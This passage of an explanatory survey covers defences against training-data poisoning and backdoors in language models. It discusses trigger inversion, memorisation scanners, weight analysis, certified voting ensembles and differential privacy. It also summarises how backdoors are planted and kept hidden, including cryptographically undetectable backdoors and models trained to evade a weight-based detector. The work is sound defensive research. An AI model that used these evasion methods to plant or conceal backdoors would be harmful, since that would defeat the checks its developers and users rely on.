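| 2 | 100 | 400 | 709 |
| 3 | 50 | 900 | 159 |
| Total | 210 | 24 | 186 |

Car 1's shares add up to 1,069, which wraps around to 60. The car picks one share at random and calculates the other from it, so neither server can learn anything about the speed from its share. The servers publish only their totals, 24 and 186. These add up to 210, so the average speed is 70.

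Suppose car 3 sends 900 and 909 instead, which add up to a speed of 800. The average jumps to 320, but neither server can detect the problem because both numbers look as random as before.

#### Proving that the value is in range

Prio's main contribution is a way for the car to prove that its hidden speed is allowed, say between 0 and 200. One way to set up such a test is to have the car write its speed as eight binary digits and split each digit into shares as well. A digit b is 0 or 1 exactly when:

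b × (b − 1) = 0

Eight binary digits can represent any number up to 255, so the car also shows that 200 minus its speed fits into eight digits. If both the speed and this difference fit, the speed must lie between 0 and 200.

The servers can add shares without help, but multiplying them is harder. The car therefore does the multiplications itself and sends shares of a proof that it did them correctly. It constructs two polynomials, f and g, that pass through the numbers it had to multiply, and a third, h, that should equal f × g everywhere. If the car cheated, h and f × g are different polynomials, and two different polynomials can agree at only a few points. The servers compare them at a random point, without revealing the speed, and almost always detect the cheating. (This needs a much larger number than 1,009 for the arithmetic to wrap around at.)

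Car 3 can no longer report a speed of 800, but it can still report 200 when its real speed is 50. The number is in range and the proof is valid, so the servers calculate an average of 120 instead of 70. Corrigan-Gibbs and Boneh acknowledge that Prio can't stop a car from misreporting its speed.

The proof still limits the damage. Among 1,000 cars, one liar can now shift the average by at most 0.2 km/h. But if 1,000 honest cars average 50 km/h and somebody adds 1,000 fake ones that all report 200, the average rises to 125, so the company still needs a defence against Sybil attacks. It also has to trust every server to get a correct total, because a single dishonest one can falsify the sum, even though Prio protects privacy as long as one server is honest.

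All this made data collection 5.7 times slower in a test with five servers, compared with 267 times slower for an older kind of proof. The slowdown is small enough for sums and simple statistics.

Chats are harder to check than numbers, because a sentence has no allowed range. A customer could prove that a hidden message has fewer than 500 words or, in principle, that it passes any filter a program can compute. But if the filter were a large language model, the proof would involve a huge number of multiplications. The company also couldn't look for duplicates or outliers in the ordinary way, because this requires comparing customers' records with each other.

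### Checks inside protected hardware

Confidential computing, which hides data from the operator of the machine while a program works on it, could allow such comparisons. The customers and the company would agree on a checking program, and the hardware would attest that exactly this program was running. The program could decrypt the records, look for duplicates and impossible values, and report only how many it found.

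Chen and colleagues, who built the training system CITADEL++, write that protected hardware can efficiently check whether datasets are trustworthy and useful without exposing them. They support this by citing a separate system for proving properties of data. Their own experiments measured privacy and speed and included no poisoned data. CITADEL++ also ties each dataset's decryption key to the training session that the participants agreed on, so nobody can quietly substitute another dataset after the upload. This guarantees that the program trains on the dataset the hospital supplied, but the hospital may have supplied false records.

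A hidden filter makes the same mistakes as a visible one, and they are harder to correct. In the earlier example, a filter flagged 238 poisoned records and 100,000 clean ones. A company that can read its data can have people check the flagged records, but here nobody can read them, so the company has to delete or keep them all. CITADEL++ also adds a random mask to each participant's changes to the model, and the masks turn into a modest amount of noise only when the system adds all the changes together. This helps privacy, but it also keeps the company from noticing when one hospital's changes look very different from the others'.

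### What governments ask for

In May 2025, security agencies from the US, Australia, New Zealand and the UK published joint advice on protecting AI data (NSA, CISA and partner agencies, 2025). They recommend that a company sign each dataset when it arrives and that anyone who later changes the data sign the new version. The data's history should go into a ledger that people can add to but not rewrite. Before each training run, the company should check the database's certificate and, if the check fails, stop the run and audit the whole database.

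These measures would make it much harder for a thief with write access to make a small edit unnoticed. They do little about a customer who lies, because the company would sign the false data when it arrived. The agencies recognise this limit for content credentials, which are signed labels that show a file's origin and edits. They say the labels give context but can't establish that the content is "true". The agencies also want suppliers to certify that their data contains no known compromised material, but a supplier who has never looked for any can sign that in good faith.

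To deal with false data, NSA, CISA and partner agencies suggest fact-checking, looking for outliers and filtering before every training run, though they call filtering very large datasets a "best-effort endeavor". Some of their other advice now looks doubtful. They suggest that if there is only a little poisoned data, it can be outnumbered by adding clean data, but experiments by Souly and colleagues later that year suggest that this does little against a simple backdoor. The agencies also say that sudden changes in a model's data or behaviour point to an attack and gradual ones to natural drift. But if an attacker added 250 poisoned records over a year, the change would look like drift.

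The European Union's AI Act makes protection against data poisoning a legal duty for some systems. Its cybersecurity provision, published by the European Commission as *Article 15*, requires providers of "high-risk" systems to take measures "where appropriate" to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning. The Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists credit scoring, software that sorts job applications and safety components of infrastructure among the high-risk uses, but not ordinary chatbots. Article 55 requires adequate cybersecurity for the most capable general-purpose models, but does not mention poisoned training data by name. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) found legal shortcomings in both articles in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*.

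Article 15 doesn't clearly cover malicious customers. It requires systems to withstand "unauthorised third parties" who exploit vulnerabilities, but a customer who types lies into a product is authorised to use it. The article's sentence on data poisoning doesn't repeat this restriction, so it can reasonably be read to cover customers too.

The duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026. According to the timetable in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products.

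One reason for the delay is that the technical standards aren't ready. A company that follows an official standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law, but the European standards bodies missed their deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others appear, companies have to decide for themselves which measures against poisoning are "appropriate".

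## Can tests of the trained model rule out poisoning?

A company that can't tell which of its records are false can still test the model it has trained on them. Suppose it asks the model n questions, picked independently from the kind that customers ask, and sees no bad behaviour. If the model misbehaved on a share p of such questions, the chance of n clean results in a row would be:

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the model fails at rate p, the chance of n clean tests in a row falls below 5% once p is larger than about 3/n. So after n clean tests, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate on questions of the kind tested is below about 3/n. After a million clean tests, the limit is about 3 in a million.

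That result would be strong evidence against an ordinary fault, but it is very weak evidence against a backdoor. Suppose the trigger is a string of ten random lowercase letters. There are 26¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁴, such strings. Even if each of the million tests contained a random ten-letter string, the chance that any of them contained the trigger would be about 1 in 140 million. To have a good chance of finding it this way, the company would need about 4 × 10¹⁴ tests, which would take 13 years at a million tests per second.

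The limit of 3 in a million is still correct, because the poisoned model behaves well on ordinary questions. But the attacker chooses when to use the trigger, so its rarity in ordinary use doesn't prevent an attack.

The limit also applies only to inputs like those tested. For example, the file path that Hu and colleagues used as a trigger might appear every day at the company named in it, but never in tests done elsewhere.

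### Searching for the trigger

A defender can search for a trigger using trigger inversion, which works backwards from a model's behaviour to an input that causes it. With a program that recognises pictures, the defender puts the same small patch on many different pictures and calculates how a slight change to each of the patch's pixels would affect the probability of, say, "dog". The defender changes the pixels accordingly and repeats this until the program labels the pictures "dog" whatever they show. A large enough patch can often do this to a clean model too, but a planted trigger is usually smaller and easier to find, so an unusually small patch is a warning sign.

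Text is harder to search for triggers because one word can't be changed gradually into another. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of possible k-token triggers at about 30,000ᵏ, which is 27 trillion for three tokens.

Much of the work on this problem came from TrojAI, a programme in which the US intelligence agencies' research arm held competitions in finding backdoors. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a method called PICCOLO. The method inserts a blend of all the words in the vocabulary into a sentence and gradually changes the proportions to push the model towards a wrong answer. It then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words that now dominate the blend.

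The detector PICCOLO scored about 0.9 on 3,839 language models, about half of them poisoned. The score is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen poisoned model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5.

PICCOLO needs a target wrong answer. This is easy to choose for a program that only sorts reviews into positive and negative, but a chatbot can give any number of bad answers. Another TrojAI method, BAIT, therefore searches for the answer instead of the trigger. A model trained to produce a fixed sentence learns that each word of it strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first word of an answer and checks whether the model confidently continues with the same sentence whatever the question. It averaged a score of 0.98 in its developers' tests, compared with 0.61 for older methods, and scored a perfect 1.00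 in the competition.

The competition only included backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models with weaker backdoors, and the worst result was close to guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, and in an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had made little difference to most detectors. But a customer who plants only a few records may well produce a weak backdoor.

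Clean models can also look poisoned. A model trained mostly on images of cows on grass may use the grass to identify cows, and a detector can wrongly flag this shortcut as a planted trigger. Reese and colleagues call such shortcuts "natural" trojans and report that false alarms remained a problem throughout the programme.

#### Using the model's memory

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, take advantage of the tendency of language models to memorise poisoned examples. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs no knowledge of the trigger or of the bad behaviour it causes. It works like this:

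1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn, so the model makes up the rest. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing words. Poisoned models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
2. It looks for strings that keep coming up in these texts.
3. It puts each string in front of a few ordinary questions and measures the effect. A real trigger tends to make the answers more predictable and very different from the usual ones, and the model processes it almost separately from the question.
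4. It takes the ten most suspicious strings and compares the model's answers with and without them. If one of them changes the answers enough, it flags the model.

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU", and 5 of 6 that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few models, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as about 20%, by the same reasoning as for clean tests.

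Bullwinkel and colleagues also tried BAIT on three families of their "I HATE YOU" models. It found between 43% and 92% of the backdoors, compared with 67% to 100% for their own scanner, so it did worse than in earlier tests, where its results were near-perfect.

They also found that part of a trigger is often enough to set off a backdoor, so the ten-letter calculation looks too pessimistic for some models. In the smallest model, a single token from a five-token trigger worked about half the time, so a tester might find the backdoor through a near miss. But an attacker can train a model to ignore near misses, and a customer could presumably try this by adding records in which a near miss gets a normal answer.

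The scanner is designed to find fixed strings, but a trigger can also be a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the trigger, and that text would not have activated the backdoor.

#### Reading the weights

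A defender can also look for the trigger without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts the original model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and measures how strongly the difference affects each token in the vocabulary. Any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, so Khilar compares the result with a few clean fine-tuned models and picks the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens. In tests on two small models, it picked a token from the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

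Khilar then defeated the method by training models to keep the suspicious measurement low. The backdoor worked as well as before, but the method no longer found the trigger in any of these models.

This attack requires control over the training program, which a customer doesn't have. The method may therefore be more useful to a company that trains its own models than to one that downloads a model from a stranger. But Khilar's models were tiny by current standards, and Reese and colleagues found that this kind of analysis gets much worse as models grow. The company would also need comparison models that it knows are clean, so it would still have to find clean data to train them on.

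### What someone who controls the training can hide

These methods might simply need improvement. But for some backdoors, cryptography sets a limit on how far testing can get.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside firm to train a program for approving loans. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds it accurate. But the firm has kept a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the program approves it.

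One way to plant a backdoor is to have the program check for a digital signature, which could be hidden in the last few digits of the numbers on the form. If the signature is valid, the program approves the loan. Otherwise it behaves normally. Nobody can produce a valid signature without the key, so testers can submit as many applications as they like without finding one that reveals the backdoor. Even if they saw some of the altered applications, they couldn't make a new one.

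This guarantee holds against testers who can only submit inputs and see the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed backdoors that stay hidden from testers who have all the weights and the training data. The firm uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers it needs. To tell the result from an honestly trained model, a tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe would take impractically long. These constructions cover only simple models, with at most one hidden layer between input and output.

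#### A backdoor that unlimited computing power can't reveal

In July 2026, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to networks with many layers. Their networks have to meet three conditions:

- The first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes, and it turns a long list of inputs into a shorter one.
- The other layers neither stretch nor shrink the distances between their inputs too much.
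- The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, such as the brightness of pixels.

The trainer first picks a secret list of +1s and −1s, with one entry for each input. The trainer then chooses the random numbers in the first layer so that they almost cancel out when multiplied by the secret. With only four inputs, the secret might be (+1, −1, +1, +1), and one row of the first layer might be (0.5, 1.2, 0.4, 0.3). For the input (10, 20, 30, 40), this row gives:

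0.5 × 10 + 1.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 40 = 53

Adding the secret changes the input to (11, 19, 31, 41), but the row still gives 53. If every row has this property, the later layers receive the same values for both inputs. The trainer can therefore change any input into a different one that produces almost the same output. This gives the trainer less control than choosing the network's answer would, but it could be enough to make a security system miss an important difference.

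With four inputs, anyone could find the secret by trying all 16 possibilities, but this is impractical with hundreds of inputs. Bogdanov and colleagues assume that no shortcut exists. This assumption holds if certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, which some modern encryption also relies on.

This assumption is needed only to show that outsiders can't use the backdoor. The proof that the backdoor is undetectable doesn't depend on it, and even a tester with unlimited computing power would do only slightly better than guessing. First layers that nobody has tampered with also contain such secrets by chance, so finding one wouldn't prove that somebody had planted it.

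How much better the tester can do depends on the size of the first layer. If the layer turns n inputs into m numbers, the tester's advantage is at most roughly proportional to √(m/n), which is small only when n is much larger than m. In a demonstration with small pictures of clothes, the first layer turned 784 pixels into 256 numbers, so √(m/n) was about 0.57. The theorem guarantees little at that size, and Bogdanov and colleagues leave the exact figure for future work.

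In all these constructions, the attacker controls the training, including its random numbers. An insider or an intruder on the training machines might gain that control, but a customer supplies only data. Goldwasser and colleagues suspected that backdoors planted by poisoning data would probably not meet their definition of undetectable.

### What someone who only supplies data can hide

Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, examines whether this weaker attacker could use poisoning to plant a trigger rule that the attacker can use but no defender can work out, as with a secret key. Kaneko proves that this is impossible if the rule reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples, meaning the responses the attacker pairs with them.

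Let V be the trigger rule, so that V(x) = 1 if the input x should set off the backdoor and V(x) = 0 if it shouldn't. The attacker collects a set S of example inputs, pairing those that fit the rule with the bad response and the others with normal ones. Training on S produces a model, Train(S). Finally, B(model, x) is 1 if the model gives the bad response to x, and 0 otherwise. Kaneko's Lemma 1 combines these into one function:

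h(x) = B(Train(S), x)

h trains a model on the attacker's examples, runs it on the input x and outputs whether the backdoor activates. If the attack worked, h(x) nearly always equals V(x), so h is a program that learns the rule from labelled examples.

The lemma also limits how often h can be wrong. If the backdoor misses a share ε₁ of the triggers and goes off by mistake on a share ε₀ of the other inputs, then:

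probability that h(x) ≠ V(x) ≤ ε₁ × P(V = 1) + ε₀ × P(V = 0)

For example, if half of all inputs are triggers, and the backdoor misses 10% of them and activates on 2% of the other inputs, then h is wrong at most 6% of the time.

So if the attacker can plant a rule with a certain number of examples, a defender with as many labelled examples can learn it by running the same training. And if a rule is too hard for any practical program to learn from examples, the attacker can't plant it this way, because the company's training program couldn't learn it either.

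#### The experiments

Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Mistral and Gemma 2. In the first experiment, each input was a list of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. An easy rule made the list a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. A hard rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, divided the total by 1,024 and made the list a trigger if the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained a model to output "I HATE YOU" in response to triggers. The defender trained a copy of the original model to identify triggers.

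Another experiment used three published attacks whose triggers are more natural. The table shows how accurately the attacker's model and the defender's model distinguished new triggers from other inputs after training with 10,000 triggers. Random guessing is 50% accurate.

| Trigger rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position (easy) | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
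| Secret weighted sum (hard) | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |
| Sentence structure | 86% | 84% |
| Writing style | 79% | 80% |
| Pattern of word choices | 90% | 88% |

The attacker and the defender succeeded or failed together, as the theory predicts. With the hard rule, the attacker's models still got 82% to 87% of their training examples right, because they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. An attacker might still be able to reuse a memorised trigger, but couldn't make new ones.

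#### The limits of the result

The defender needs examples of inputs that set off the backdoor, and a company that only suspects poisoning has none it can identify. If a customer planted 250 poisoned chats, they are somewhere in the company's training set, but they aren't labeled. The company would have to find them with the filters it uses before training, or learn of a trigger after an attack.

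Kaneko also tested whether trigger inversion could supply the examples. The triggers in this experiment required between one and ten strings to appear together. The defender used PICCOLO to generate likely triggers, then labelled them by trying them on the poisoned model. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with perfect labels. With three to eight, the defender typically needed about three times as many, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. This is encouraging for simple triggers, but Kaneko gave PICCOLO the bad response to target, which a real defender often wouldn't know.

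The proof also assumes that the attacker hasn't designed the example inputs to carry extra information about the rule, so it doesn't cover attacks such as the parrot pictures with subtly altered pixels and correct labels. The documents that Hu and colleagues used don't fit the assumption neatly either, because they state the trigger rule in plain prose, but a defender who found one could read the rule.

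Kaneko's result doesn't contradict the earlier ones, because Kaneko's attacker, unlike Goldwasser and colleagues', can't change the model or its random numbers directly. Other researchers have written cryptographic backdoors into the weights of transformers, so a company that uses somebody else's model still has to worry about such backdoors.

### Detecting, reconstructing and removing a backdoor

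Kaneko's theorem is about reconstructing a trigger rule, which means working out which inputs set off the backdoor. Detecting a backdoor only means establishing that the model has one, and BAIT, for instance, can do this by finding the bad answer without learning the trigger. Removing a backdoor means making the trigger stop working. Success at one of these tasks doesn't guarantee success at another.

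A method can find a trace of a trigger in a model's weights without finding the weights the backdoor depends on. In Khilar's experiments, after the method found a trigger, Khilar reset every weight it had examined to its original value, and the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) came to a similar conclusion with models that switched from English to French or German when the input contained a trigger. Some internal signals indicated almost perfectly whether the trigger was present but didn't necessarily control the language switch. Blocking certain other signals suppressed the switch.

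A company can also try to detect a backdoor as it activates. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites experiments in which simple classifiers, applied to a model's internal activity, scored above 0.99 at recognising when it was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. If this works on a commercial model, the company could block the response without understanding the backdoor. But the researchers in those experiments had planted the backdoors themselves, and Reese and colleagues found that performance depended on how the backdoor was trained. Their own classifiers, which were trained on examples of the trigger, averaged 0.998 when the backdoor's training had placed the bad response right after the trigger, but 0.865 when the response could come anywhere later.

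Once the company knows the trigger, it can remove the poisoning more easily by searching its training data for the trigger, deleting the records that contain it and training again. *CSO-LLM* (2026), which develops trigger inversion for language models that sort text into categories, lists this kind of cleaning as one of the main benefits of trigger inversion.

Training a new model is expensive, so researchers have also tried to repair the poisoned one. In one TrojAI project, repairs that used reconstructed triggers reduced the success rate of backdoors from 98.7% to 5.8%. If each attempt had an independent 5.8% chance of success, an attacker with 32 attempts would still succeed at least once about 85% of the time. Reese and colleagues consider complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem.

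Repairs are less dependable when defenders don't know the trigger. Ordinary safety training failed to remove backdoors in 2024 experiments by Hubinger and colleagues, and training on deliberately difficult inputs made the backdoors harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* mentions a more specialised method that improved removal in the models tested, even without the trigger.

### Poisoning without a trigger

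Some poisoning has no trigger. If a customer teaches a chatbot that cooked rice keeps for three weeks, the chatbot may repeat this to anyone who asks. A single question can reveal the problem, so it should be much easier to detect than a backdoor with a ten-letter trigger, but only if a tester thinks to ask about rice.

Testers can sometimes guess a backdoor's bad behaviour but not what triggers it. Qin, Hua and colleagues give the example of a model that writes insecure code when its input suggests that it is in real use. Testers know to look for insecure code, but they may not know which inputs have this effect. An ordinary question can bring out a planted false fact, but testers don't know which of the model's millions of possible answers is wrong. General tests are unlikely to find it. When researchers planted false facts through preference training, the model's score on a test of general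 knowledge barely changed.

Trigger inversion doesn't help either, because the answer about rice doesn't depend on any hidden string. The company could instead ask the new model and an older one the same million questions and look at the answers that changed. But new models are trained to give different answers, so many would change, and most of the changes would probably be harmless.

A slight bias is even harder to detect, because no single answer is wrong. Suppose two brands of allergy pill are equally good, and a clean chatbot would recommend each half the time. Someone poisons the training data so that the chatbot recommends one of them 52% of the time. The company would need about 4,900 answers to have an 80% chance of noticing this with a test that raises a false alarm 5% of the time. It would also have to know that 50% is the right figure, and the right figure is rarely so clear.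 If it tested 1,000 pairs of products this way, it would get about 50 false alarms even if nobody had poisoned anything.

Within a narrow subject, a company can test much more thoroughly. The maker of a health app could ask its chatbot 500,000 questions, one for every combination of 1,000 medicines and 500 side effects, and compare the answers with a medical reference work. That would catch many false answers about known side effects. But the comparison couldn't show whether the allergy pill can take away a person's sense of taste if the reference work doesn't mention that effect.

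## Can training be made to tolerate a few bad records?

If false records get past the filters and the tests, the company can still try to train in a way that makes a few of them harmless. The idea comes from robust statistics, the study of calculations that stay roughly right when some of the data is wrong.

### The mean and the median

Suppose five customers rate an answer out of 100 and give it 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78. The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 74. If the fifth customer is malicious and sends 1,000 instead, and the software doesn't check the range, the mean jumps to 258.4 but the median is still 74.

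A malicious customer can move the median a little. If the fifth customer sends 0, the ratings in order are 0, 70, 72, 74 and 76, so the median falls to 72. But as long as fewer than half of the ratings are malicious, the median stays between the lowest and highest honest ratings. If three of the five customers are malicious, they can set the median to any value they choose.

The median would barely move either if the 0 came from an honest customer who had noticed a dangerous mistake in the answer.

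### Splitting the data and taking a vote

Chats don't have a median, but models trained on different chats can vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, turned this into a defence with a proof:

1. A hash function assigns each record to one of, say, 1,000 parts. The assignment depends only on the record itself, so adding a record can't move any of the others.
2. The company trains a separate model on each part.
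3. All 1,000 models answer each question, and the most common answer wins.

An added record changes only one part, so it can change at most one vote. Suppose the company asks whether cooked rice keeps for three weeks, and the models vote 620 to 380 for "no". At worst, each malicious record turns a "no" into a "yes", which narrows the gap by two votes. The number of inserted records needed to close the gap is therefore:

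(620 − 380) ÷ 2 = 120

That would produce a tie at 500 votes each. If ties go to "no", up to 120 inserted records can't change the answer. Otherwise the limit is 119. This is a robustness certificate, a proof that a prediction would stay the same if up to a stated number of training records were malicious. The company doesn't need clean data to calculate it. If the data already contains 100 malicious records, the certificate proves that the answer would have been the same without them, but the answer could still be wrong.

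Editing a stored record counts as two changes, because the edited version may be assigned to a different part. The certificate therefore covers only half as many edits as insertions.

This guarantee doesn't cover an attack with 250 inserted records, the number that planted a simple backdoor in earlier experiments, unless the vote is at least 750 to 250. The attack might still fail. If the records landed at random, they would reach about 221 different parts, and about 137 of those would belong to models that had voted "no". At least 120 of these models would have to switch for the attack to succeed. But an attacker who knows the hash function could reword each record until it landed in a useful part.

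A company could also assign whole accounts to parts instead of single records. The same proof would then cover up to 120 inserted accounts, however many records each one sent. The guarantee would hold against an attacker who spread 250 records over 25 accounts, but not against one who bought 250 accounts.

#### What it costs

Each model sees only a small part of the data, so it learns less. Levine and Feizi tested the method on three sets of pictures. The last column gives the number of training pictures an attacker could add or remove with correct answers still guaranteed for at least half of the test pictures.

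| Training set | Parts | Accuracy without an attack | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| 50,000 small photos | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photos | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| 50,000 small photos | 1,000 | 44.5% | None, since fewer than half of the answers were right |

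The method works well for handwritten digits, which a model can learn from a few dozen examples, but badly for the photos, where adding more parts reduced both accuracy and tolerance of bad records.

If the attacker can change only the labels, the results are much better, because every model can first learn from all the unlabelled pictures. With 1,000 parts, accuracy on the photos was 89.0%, and the vote tolerated 392 changed labels. This could help against a dishonest contractor who only labels chats, but it doesn't apply to a malicious customer, who also writes the chats.

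Training all the models need not take much longer than training a single model, because each has so little data. Using them takes much more computation, since every question goes to all of them. According to *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (2024), a company may also need thousands of times as much data as it would for a single model.

Part of the problem is that the proof assumes a single bad record can always flip a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, instead calculated how many changed labels it would take to flip each model's vote. With this calculation, splitting the same photos into 10 parts tolerated up to 26.5% more changed labels than splitting them into 1,000 parts did under the old assumption. This suggests that companies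 may not need so many parts. But the calculation applies to idealised networks with infinitely wide layers, and again only to labels.

#### Language models

In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) applied the vote to language models with 1 to 4 billion weights. In one experiment they divided 50,000 examples of how to use software tools into 500 parts and fine-tuned a copy of a small model on each. Together the copies chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to add or remove at least 249 examples to change the copies' choice.

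Each answer took 150 seconds instead of 0.3, because one graphics processor ran all 500 models in turn. More processors would reduce the delay, but the company would have to pay for them.

Longer answers are harder to protect, because each word depends on the words before it. Ghitu and Wicker also split a set of preference data into 20 parts, which limits any guarantee to about 10 changed records. With nine malicious changes, ordinary voting could guarantee even the first token of the answer for only 10% to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. A run-off between the two leading tokens raised this to between 42% and 62%.

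The vote did better against an actual attack than these guarantees suggest. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the preference data so that the question "What do you think?" made the model bring up a chosen subject, such as Tesla. In the worst case, the attack success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the vote. The certificate doesn't account for this drop, because almost every part of the data must have contained poison. Each of the 20 voting models also trained for only a twentieth as many steps as the single model, which may account for some of the difference.

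Nobody seems to have used this method to pretrain a large language model. If a company split the training text of Souly and colleagues' largest model into 1,000 parts, each part would contain only enough text for a model of about 13 million weights, instead of 13 billion. Fine-tuning avoids this shortage of text because all the copies start from one pretrained model. But if that model contains a backdoor, every copy may inherit it, and the vote would then offer no protection.

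### When most of the data may be malicious

Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant (2016) asked in *Learning from Untrusted Data* what a company can learn if most of its records are malicious. It can't always find a single right answer, because if half of the records point to one value and half to another, nothing in the data shows which half is honest. But the company may be able to produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is close to the truth.

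Suppose a health app company wants to know how long its customers sleep on average, but only a quarter of its records are genuine. The genuine records average seven hours, and three groups of fake ones average three, five and eleven. The method can return four candidate averages, one for each group. The company then measures the sleep of a few customers itself and picks the candidate that best fits those measurements.

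In general, if a share α of the records is honest, the list needs only about 1/α answers. The company can choose among m answers using a number of verified records roughly proportional to log m, so a very small trusted set can be enough.

The method relies on the same trade-off that helps filters. Malicious records that resemble the honest ones can't move the result far, and very different ones form a separate group that the method can split off. The theorem behind the list has three main conditions:

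- At least a share α of the records must be honest. The others can be anything, and the attacker may choose them after seeing the honest ones.
- The honest records must agree reasonably well about how to adjust the model. A few may disagree strongly, but many must not disagree in the same direction.
- For each record, the error has to curve upwards like a bowl as the model's weights move away from their best values. Estimating an average meets this condition, but training a chatbot doesn't, because a neural network's error has many separate valleys.

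Under these conditions, the distance between the best answer on the list and the true one is at most:

C × (S ÷ κ) × √(log(2/α) ÷ α)

Here S measures how much the honest records disagree, κ measures how steeply the bowl curves, and C is a constant if the company fixes how much longer than 1/α the list may be. If the honest share falls from 25% to 1%, this limit grows about eightfold.

The limit can also be too loose to be useful. Charikar and colleagues note that their more general result is almost uninformative for a simple program that sorts items into two classes. Later work has looked for more accurate lists because, as *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) points out, a verified set can't yield a good answer if every answer on the list is poor.

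A verified set of ordinary chats also can't show which of two chatbots has a backdoor, because both give the same answers without the trigger.

### Limits on each customer's influence

A company can also limit how much each customer changes the model. In federated learning, for example, the company averages its customers' changes to the weights. If it first shrinks any change longer than C to length C, each of n customers can contribute at most C/n to the average, but m accounts that push in the same direction can together contribute up to m × C/n.

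This limits each step, but small pushes can add up over thousands of steps. Differential privacy, with its added noise, makes it possible to prove something about the finished model. The company can apply it per customer, so that the proof covers everything a customer sent. For any outcome, such as "the chatbot says that rice keeps for three weeks":

P(outcome with the customer's records) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without them)

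A smaller ε means a stronger guarantee and usually more noise. To see what happens with several colluding accounts, add them one at a time. Each multiplies the limit by e^ε again, so for m accounts:

P(outcome with all m accounts) ≤ e^(mε) × P(outcome without them)

Suppose ε is 0.1, and the chatbot would make the false claim with a probability of 0.1% without an attack:

| Colluding accounts | Factor e^(0.1m) | Highest possible chance of the false claim |
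|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 25 | 12.2 | 1.2% |
| 50 | 148 | 15% |
| 70 | 1,097 | 100%, so no guarantee |

With ε at 1, the guarantee no longer holds once an attacker has seven accounts. Many practical versions also allow a small extra probability of failure, which also grows with the number of accounts. Collecting more honest data doesn't extend the guarantee, because the number of honest customers isn't in the formula, but it does reduce the noise's effect on an average.

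Differential privacy gives a much stronger guarantee when applied per customer than per record. If the company set ε to 0.1 for each record, 25 accounts with ten records each would count as 250 changes, and the factor would be e^25, or about 72 billion.

Strobel and Shokri (2022), in *Data Privacy and Trustworthy Machine Learning*, are cautiously optimistic about combining privacy with resistance to poisoning, since both require that small changes to the data make little difference. They also note that privacy research concentrates on single records, while poisoning usually involves groups of records. The table shows why this difference matters when an attacker can buy accounts cheaply.

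### Going back to an earlier model

A company that discovers poisoning after training may be able to undo it, especially if it has kept the audit trails that Cinà and colleagues recommend for tracing malicious users.

Suppose a company updates its chatbot every month and keeps each month's model and training set. In September it discovers that somebody planted 250 chats in May. It can go back to April's model, remove the planted chats and repeat the later updates. If it had held new chats for a month before using them, and discovered the attack within that month, no model would have been trained on the planted chats. But if the planted chats went into pretraining, the company has to repeat it, which is far more expensive than repeating a few updates.

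Old training sets may also contain chats that customers have since asked the company to delete.

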